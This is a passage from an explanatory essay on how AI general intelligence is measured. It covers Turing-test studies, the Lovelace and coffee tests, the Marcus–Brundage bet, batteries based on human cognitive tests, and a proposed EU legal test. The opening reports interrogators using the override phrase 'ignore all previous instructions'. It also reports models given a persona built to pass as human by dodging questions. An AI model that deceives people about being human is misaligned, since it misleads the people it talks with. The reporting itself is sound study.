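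The sample was small enough that the judges' true accuracy could be nearly two thirds, and they asked only about five questions each. The San Diego researchers had supplied the persona themselves. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how. The Finnish team instead described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The model proposed a young adult who forgets details, dodges questions and avoids balanced arguments.

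Even so, nobody has shown that a model can get through hours of questioning by motivated experts. The interrogators who did best in San Diego typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", and an expert would start with those tactics.

### Creativity, coffee, a degree and a job

Long before this, critics had proposed feats they thought would be harder to fake. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) complained that Turing's game encourages programmers to build programs that trick the judge. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. A machine passes if its designer cannot explain how it produced something, and it did so by a process it can repeat rather than by a hardware fluke.

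Riedl reports the objection that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build it could explain its output given enough time. Language models add to the problem with the test's wording, because their developers can explain how training works but not why a model chose a particular rhyme. Any chatbot that can write a limerick, however poor, would pass if the test is read loosely, and no machine would pass if it is read strictly. Outsiders also can't use the test, because they have no way of knowing what the designer can explain.

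Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, needs only black-box access. A human evaluator asks for a story, a painting or some other work that meets certain conditions. One of his examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto anything too hard for an average person. The evaluator adds conditions one at a time until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number it meets across many evaluators. No story generator could pass in 2014, but ordinary chatbots now write the talking-cat story in seconds. Riedl set no score at which a machine would count as intelligent, so the test can only rank machines.

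Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed sending a robot into an average American home to make a cup of coffee. The robot would have to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. In January 2024 the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot operating a pod coffee maker after training on videos of people doing it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh had a robotic arm make coffee from spoken instructions while they changed things around it. Neither robot had to do the hard part, walking into a stranger's kitchen and finding everything. No robot seems to have passed the full test yet. A model without a body would also fail it, however many kinds of desk work the model could do.

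The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a test in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. Language models have been passing individual university exams for years, but a degree also involves laboratory work, group projects and building on the previous year's learning. No robot appears to have tried it, and most models would be replaced before they could finish a three-year course.

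Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. It measures progress by the share of ordinary paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted one system that could learn any of these jobs, not thousands of specialised programs, so this is the closest of the four to a test of generality. It is also the furthest from being passed, since even on freelance projects done entirely at a computer, the best agents still do worse than professionals more often than not.

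### Four tests in a bundle

A narrow program might pass any one of these tests, so an obvious remedy is to require several at once. The forecasting site Metaculus did this when it asked when the first "weakly general" AI would be announced. A single system would have to:

- pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which meant fooling half the judges;
- reach a human-level score on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
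- score at or above the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn and finish *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game, in under 100 hours of play.

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A person knows at once that "it" means the trophy, and the puzzle's inventors thought a machine would need common sense to work this out. In 2019 researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters, on a large set of similar puzzles, and it got around 90 per cent of the originals right. RoBERTa could not hold a conversation, and it was well below the EU's marker of one billion parameters. Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could do little except play games. GPT-4 passed the SAT mark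 in 2023.

The Loebner contest ended in 2019 without awarding the silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called winning that medal the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to identify the machine. The San Diego results suggest that models with a persona could now meet this criterion.

The Metaculus forecasters' median date for meeting all four criteria was at one point 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold. One trader there bet against meeting that deadline because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single system must meet every criterion. Different programs have now met or come close to each criterion, but no developer appears to have tested one system on all four, and there is little commercial reason to teach a language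 model to play a forty-year-old game.

The single-system rule doesn't guarantee generality, which was its purpose. A developer could train one model on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles, chat transcripts and one video game, and it might be bad at everything else. A later Metaculus question is much harder to satisfy this way. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

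### The ten-task bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, has been offering bets of this kind for years. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his predictions about AI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a smaller bet on 30 December 2024, with terms set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage). If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would have to be about 91 per cent sure of winning for those stakes to be fair to him.

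Both men agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A task counts if it is feasible at a modest cost, for instance a million dollars of compute and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it yet. A panel of judges will decide. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

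In early 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the right-hand column below gives an estimate of how the judges might see each task now.

| Task | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Probably feasible. Leading models can process video, but a whole unseen film is a much longer test than a clip. |
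| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met. A long novel fits into a leading model's input, and Metaculus forecasters gave 99 per cent for success before 2030. |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Probably feasible for a model that can search and check sources. The judges would have to rate the prose. |
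| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open. Agents have finished old games such as *Pokémon*, but walkthroughs of those are all over the web. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Probably feasible. Courts still catch lawyers filing invented citations, but software can check each one against a database. |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Close. Agents now rewrite far larger programs, but a rewrite can be compared with the original, and "bug-free" is a very high bar. |
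| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | Not met. No AI-written book has that kind of reputation. |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met, for the same reason. |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Open. AI has settled several famous open problems in mathematics, but the judges would have to count mathematics as science. |
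| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met in general, but the amended terms ask for success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. |

Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI must complete all the others, including the video games and the Nobel-calibre discovery. The outcome may depend more on how the judges interpret "almost any" and "paradigm-shifting" than on what AI can do.

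A win for Marcus would be weak evidence about whether AI is generally intelligent, because people count as generally intelligent even though hardly any of them can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. By Marcus and Brundage's own grading, ordinary adults would be expected to manage only four of the ten tasks. A win for Brundage would be more informative, particularly if much the same system did most of the tasks.

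### The charge of moving goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that sceptics name something only a real intelligence could do and then, once a machine does it, decide that it never required intelligence. If people can withdraw any test that a machine passes, nothing a machine does could count as evidence of intelligence.

The sceptics reply that a pass can show that the test was a bad one. Solving Winograd schemas was supposed to require common sense about the world, but RoBERTa, a model that could do very little else, solved most of them. It would be silly to keep treating the schemas as a sign of general intelligence just because somebody once said they were.

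Both sides have a point, and the date of an objection helps show which side is right about it. An objection made before any machine passed the Turing test can't be an excuse for ignoring the result, and critics raised such objections for decades. Block made his argument about stored conversations in 1981, and Bringsjord made his complaint about tricksters in 2001. Riedl called the test too easy in Slate's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014), when no serious system had passed it. Someone who praised the test until 2025 and dismissed it afterwards has more need to explain the change.

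In the Turing test, though, the standard for passing also changes without anyone deciding to change it, so a pass in 2026 would not mean the same thing as a pass in 1990. In 1950, sonnets and chess seemed like good ways to identify the human. Now that computers are good at both, interrogators look for typos, sarcasm and ignorance. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that this idea will keep changing as people get used to AI.

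Enthusiasts have changed the criteria too, as when the organisers of the 2014 event treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, Marcus has already agreed in writing what would count against him. The bet's main attraction is that its written terms and outside judges protect against changes by either side.

A sceptic who abandons a test after a machine passes it should also be able to say what that machine still can't do. This was easy with the early winners. Goostman couldn't play *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore couldn't chat, and RoBERTa could do neither. It is harder with today's leading models, which can do many of these things without separate training for each. That breadth is better evidence of generality than a pass on any one test.

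## Batteries modelled on human cognitive tests

Testing how broad a machine's abilities are requires a list of abilities to test, and it's hard to choose one without being arbitrary. Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Over more than a century, they gave large groups many kinds of tests and worked out which abilities tend to go together. Two groups of researchers have recently drawn on that work to test AI.

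### How psychologists map human abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Somebody with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Scores on some pairs of tests correlate much more strongly than others, and a statistical method called factor analysis uses those differences to group the tests.

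Suppose 1,000 people take three tests of word knowledge and three of abstract puzzles. Scores on any two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Scores on a word test and a puzzle test correlate at 0.4. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations. Two factors are enough here, one for words and one for puzzles. Because these two factors are correlated, a third, more general factor can account for what they share.

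The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results in this way and published his findings in 1993. His work, combined with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as memory, acquired knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, g.

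*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and reports that almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one now follow it. Psychologists still argue over parts of the theory, including whether scores for broad abilities add much information beyond the overall score.

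### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The team included Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, the sceptic from the ten-task bet. They took ten broad abilities from CHC, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and divided those points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for instance, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), understanding what other people know (2), planning (1) and adapting to unstated rules (1).

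| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about the probabilities of dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
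| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and answer questions without making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
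| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

One task checks whether a model makes things up by asking how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened. To test adaptation, the paper suggests the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each move was right. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation but full marks for deduction and planning.

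The paper describes kinds of task and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and readers can decide whether they trust the grader. This makes the battery harder to train for than a published benchmark. The paper also recommends rewording questions in case a model has seen them before. However, two careful graders could easily arrive at different totals.

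Full marks require more than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents somebody who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree would not be enough. They also acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. Doubling the weight of GPT-5's three best abilities would raise its total from 57 to 66 per cent, while doubling the weight of its three worst would lower it to 49.

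Both totals are out of date, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the dimensions. The figure of 57 per cent describes one model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

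### The zero for memory

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, despite its broad knowledge. Training puts knowledge into a model's parameters, which normally stay the same once training is over. During a conversation the model can also use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but that text is gone when the conversation ends. The memory tests therefore use questions about earlier sessions, for example about the ending of a novel that the user showed the system the day before.

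Developers can work around this by making the context window long enough to hold a whole codebase, or by adding software that searches stored documents and pastes the relevant parts into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and stop working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking things up in a database is no substitute for learning. As one alternative, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

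An examiner with black-box access would find this distinction hard to apply. If a system correctly recalls an address from that morning, the examiner can't tell whether its weights changed or a program found the address in a file. The task as written requires only the address. A fairer approach is to make the task hard enough that a poor workaround fails, for instance by spreading the relevant experience over a month of conversations. If the system still passes, it's unclear why anyone judging its behaviour should mark it down for the workaround.

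### Adding up an uneven profile

GPT-5's total equals the average of its ten scores, which in percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90 per cent, though Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

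A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes weaknesses much more. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero. GPT-4's is also zero, so this measure shows none of the progress between the two models.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise, using a family of averages that includes both of these:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

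Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises uneven scores most of the three. For two scores of 100 and 25, the results are 62.5, 50 and 40. If the scores are equal, all three means are the same.

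Fourati plots the result for every value of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve as the final score. This gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. The calculation uses a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes little difference. In a second example, with 17 ordinary benchmarks and four newer models, some pairs of models with similar averages got quite different final scores because one model's results were more uneven than the other's.

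These numbers depend heavily on how zeros are treated. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works, and therefore reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would be 39 and its final score about 36 instead of 24. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models' memory storage as "near 0%", but they award points in steps far too coarse to distinguish 0 from 1 per cent, so a difference their test cannot detect could raise the final score by half.

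The result also depends on how finely one divides abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged these and other parts to get 60 per cent for auditory processing, but the geometric mean of the same parts is nearly zero. Using the geometric mean also lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 per cent to 19, or to 5 if every part counts equally. Fourati concludes that even 24 per cent is too generous. One could equally conclude that the method can give almost anyone a very low score, because most people can't do at least one thing on a long enough list.

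Fourati also argues that 24 per cent fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of puzzles, better than the ordinary average does. Versions of the model solved between 10 and 18 per cent of the puzzles. This is weak support, since the ordinary average would have looked like the better fit on an easier benchmark.

One very low score may not rule out general intelligence. Blind people would score close to zero for visual processing, but they are generally intelligent. Memory may matter more. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he could not live independently. Fourati's formula treats a zero for visual processing the same as a zero for memory, because it does not account for what each ability is for.

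### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind prefers not to add the scores up. Its earlier framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), rated systems on both performance and generality. Performance levels ranged from "emerging" to "superhuman", with "competent" in between, meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult. The framework classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI. It provided a vocabulary for comparing systems but no set of tests.

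In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a way to do the testing. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more widely, and settled on ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which includes knowing how sure one is of an answer;
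- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a tempting wrong response.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

The list differs from the CHC battery in ways that would change a model's results. Speed is not one of the ten, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure it. They also don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because that division describes the human brain and may not suit a machine. They care about how well a system keeps track of information. A model that relies on saved notes could therefore do well on their memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues would say the notes hide a weakness.

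Evaluators first give the system many tasks, each testing a particular faculty. They vary the format, keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties, and report the percentages with an estimate of their uncertainty.

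The main improvement on the earlier battery is the comparison with measured human performance. Burnell and colleagues say previous efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. But their own paper profiles only three imaginary systems, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a real one.

On their reading, a system that scores below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, and one that beats the median in all ten can match at least half the sample. Few people would beat the median in all ten. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would do it. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, the figure would be about one in eleven. Falling short of this standard is therefore good evidence that a system has a gap, but not that it lacks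 general intelligence, since most adults would fall short too.

Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. This suits outside evaluators, who usually can't test the parts separately. But the same model can look more intelligent with better software around it, which they compare to deciding that a person becomes cleverer when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz tests searching instead of memory if the system can use the internet. At minimum, they require that people in the comparison group get the same tools.

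### What the Kaggle competition produced

Most of the tests the framework needs did not yet exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identified the biggest gaps as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They invited the public to fill these gaps through a competition on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design a benchmark and try it on leading models. Prizes totalled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

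One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes the aim as separating models that solve a new problem from those that recognise an old one. Another blog post, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, is by a pair who entered benchmarks for metacognition and executive functions and won a prize for the executive functions benchmark. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that a grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also relays complaints from the discussion site Hacker News that an AI had obviously written another winning entry.

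The complaint is second-hand, and a benchmark written by an AI might still be good. It would be more useful to know whether each winning test isolates the faculty it is supposed to measure, and how a representative group of adults scores on it. Entrants had only a month, which is little time to recruit and test such a group. It is safest to treat the winning tests as candidates for the first stage of the protocol.

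### Whether human tests suit machines

All of this work uses a classification of human abilities that may not fit machines. Factor analysis groups tests whose scores vary together across people. Those scores might not correlate across AI models, in which case the groups would have no clear meaning for them.

A short vocabulary test is a good indicator of general intelligence in people, because they differ in how easily they pick up words from what they hear and read. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its large vocabulary is poor evidence of how well it learns or reasons, even though the test measures that vocabulary accurately.

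The same problem can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4 got no points for questions about letters, such as which one is missing from "do_r". An adult who failed those questions probably could not read. But GPT-4 got full marks for writing, and it struggled with letters because it received text as tokens instead of single letters.

GPT-4's total was also lower because the version tested could not see or hear. It could not earn the 20 points for visual and auditory processing, or the 8 of 10 working memory points that depend on sounds and images. A text-only model could therefore score at most 72 per cent, even if it reasoned perfectly. That limit makes sense if AGI means matching everything an adult's mind can do, but it would be misleading to treat the missing 28 points as a sign of poor reasoning.

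Human tests can miss abilities too. Factor analysis finds only abilities that vary between people, so it misses any that practically all adults have equally, however important, and a machine might lack one of these. A machine may also have abilities that people don't. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of perceiving the world by laser scanning and producing images directly. A battery whose maximum score is set at the human level can't measure how far a system exceeds that level. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, so no later model can score higher on that part of the test, however much better it is at mathematics.

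A further objection is that people who see human-level performance may wrongly infer that human-like processes produced it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call this the "ascription fallacy". They criticise Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

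Da Pelo and colleagues used one of these experiments, a game in which players make two linked choices and learn from rewards. They gave other language models a description of the game but no special training on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Systems built in different ways can evidently produce similar behaviour, so the similarity doesn't show that any of them thinks as people do. The study tested how well models predict human behaviour, not how well they do on intelligence tests, but the same caution applies to inferring something about a model's "working memory" from its score.

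This objection applies more strongly to Hendrycks and colleagues, since they want to find out whether AI has the "underlying" abilities that people have. They defend their approach by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any attempt to make the idea concrete has to start with humans. They also think that narrow tests make it harder than broad ones do for an AI to use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that AI's abilities look too uneven to study systematically only because of these workarounds.

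Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities missing from their list of ten faculties, so they call the list a starting point. They say explicitly that they are measuring what a system can do, not how it does it, which largely avoids the ascription fallacy. They can't yet show how well the faculties predict performance on practical work, and they say this needs more research.

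These replies justify using the list. If AGI means matching people across their cognitive abilities, it makes sense to check a system against a catalogue of human abilities, whether or not those abilities go together in machines. But the replies don't justify generalising from the results as psychologists do. A psychologist can give someone a few hours of tests and predict fairly well how that person will do on others, because a great deal of data shows that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. An examiner can't assume the same of a machine without comparable data on many AI models. Until that data exists, a good score on a test of planning trips is evidence about planning trips and similar tasks, and an examiner who cares about something else has to test that as well.

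Requiring full marks on either battery would be far too strict a test for general-purpose AI. GPT-4 scored zero for four of the ten abilities and 27 per cent overall, yet people were already using it to write, translate, program and answer questions on thousands of subjects. A regulator could still use such a profile with much lower pass marks and fewer abilities. Burden and colleagues propose four broad domains for that purpose.

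## A proposed legal test based on measured abilities

The EU AI Act requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it doesn't say which tasks or how well. Burden and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a model meets this requirement using only its answers, not its training compute. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the study in 2025, one of six by outside experts. The study is advice to the Commission, not its policy, and it leaves officials to choose the pass mark.

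### The procedure

The examiner first decides what to test. The Act regulates models, but people mostly use systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a passage of the Act under which a model needs "the addition of further components", such as a user interface, to become a system. Such components can improve a model's results, so Burden and colleagues want the rules to specify them in advance and allow every model the same ones. An outsider with black-box access may be unable to ensure this, because a company's chat service can run a web search without telling the user.

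The examiner then excludes any system that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be typed, spoken or given as a few worked examples. This step removes weather-forecasting and speech-transcription models without a long test, however much compute was used to train them.

The remaining models take tests in four domains:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
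- comprehension and expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful material;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The four abilities come from a list of 14 that an earlier study of AI and work drew up, partly from CHC theory. Burden and colleagues left out the other ten, which include memory, planning, vision and social understanding. They consider the four a minimum and accept that another selection could be defensible. A model has to show competence in only one medium, so a speech model could reason aloud.

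For each of the four domains, the examiner finds how demanding a task can be before the model fails half the time. The examiner then converts that level to a scale based on human performance and combines the results into one verdict.

### How ADeLe scores a model

Burden and colleagues recommend finding those levels with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, ranging from law-school admission tests to Olympiad mathematics. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand and had GPT-4o rate every question on each, from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high). A puzzle about what follows from statements such as "all A are B" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

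Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The check shows that a model can apply the rubrics much as people who know them well do, but it can't show that the rubrics measure the right things.

Rating demands separately helps to explain why a model fails. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions and is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each addition right 95 per cent of the time will pass only about 60 per cent of such questions, even though the arithmetic is easy. ADeLe has a separate scale for the volume of work, so length alone doesn't raise a question's rating for mathematical difficulty. Another scale rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have seen common questions in training.

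The examiner gives the model all the questions and, for each demand, plots the share of correct answers at each level. This plot is called a subject-characteristic curve, where the "subject" is the model. To plot level 3 for logical reasoning, for example, the examiner uses only questions that rate 3 for logic and no more than 3 for anything else. Otherwise the model might lose marks for logic on a question it failed because the chemistry was too hard.

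The points usually slope downwards, and the examiner fits a smooth curve to them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s × (d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, s is how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability level. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. LLaMA-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, had an ability level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. If s were 1, it would get about 79 per cent of level 3 questions right and 33 per cent of level 5 questions.

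An ability level is more stable than a percentage score. LLaMA-3.1-405B answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its score to below 40 per cent, but its curve and ability level of 4.3 would stay the same. The calculation also uses only one model's answers, so a new release from another company can't change the result. Both properties suit a legal test, and the examiner needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Running the full set of questions takes a few hours to thousands of hours of processor time, depending on the model, and a shortened set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profiles.

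The scores are less reliable at the extremes. The rubrics stop at 5 and few questions are that hard, so an ability level above 5 comes from extending the curve past the data. To fix where the curve ends, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model would score zero, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. Low scores are affected by how they calculate ability, which is as the area under the curve. For a strong model this area is almost the same as the halfway point, but a weak model that fails most questions at every level still gets a small positive score.

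### How well the ratings predict success

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do, so a verdict based on four domains has to hold for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this by training a small statistical program for each of 15 language models to predict which questions the model would get right. The program's only inputs were each question's 18 demand ratings and how hard the answer was to guess.

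The program's accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that it gave better odds to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions of kinds it had already seen, 0.81 on new kinds of task, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar material (0.84) but worse on new benchmarks (0.69).

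Burden and colleagues overstate ADeLe's performance when they report that it "routinely achieved AUROC scores of 0.85 or higher". It reached 0.85 for only five of the 15 models on familiar kinds of question, and for none on new benchmarks. The strongest model in the study was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and ADeLe's score for it fell from 0.85 on familiar kinds of question to 0.71 on new benchmarks. That is still much better than guessing, but new benchmarks are the closest match to what a regulator needs to predict.

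The prediction program also learned directly from each model's successes and failures, using all the ratings, and never used the models' ability levels. The legal test instead averages a model's ability across four domains. The program's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions hard, but weaker evidence that a four-domain average can identify which models will handle a wide range of tasks.

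### Which models would pass

Burden and colleagues tried their procedure on the same 15 models. The table gives each model's average ability level and the highest of three possible pass marks it meets. The "distilled" models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger model R1.

| Model | Parameters | Average ability | Highest pass mark met |
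|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 1.3 billion | 0.57 | none |
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1.61 | none |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | undisclosed | 2.30 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 2.35 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 11 billion | 2.63 | none |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2.85 | none |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.0 |
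| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 3.90 | 3.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| o1-mini | undisclosed | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| o1 | undisclosed | 5.33 | 4.5 |

Eight models pass if the required average is 3.0, four pass at 4.0, and only o1 passes at 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a pass mark, but they say 4.0 seems to include the models that experts would intuitively call general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, but it averages 3.90 and so fails. It's hard to defend a test that excludes GPT-4o, which could write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

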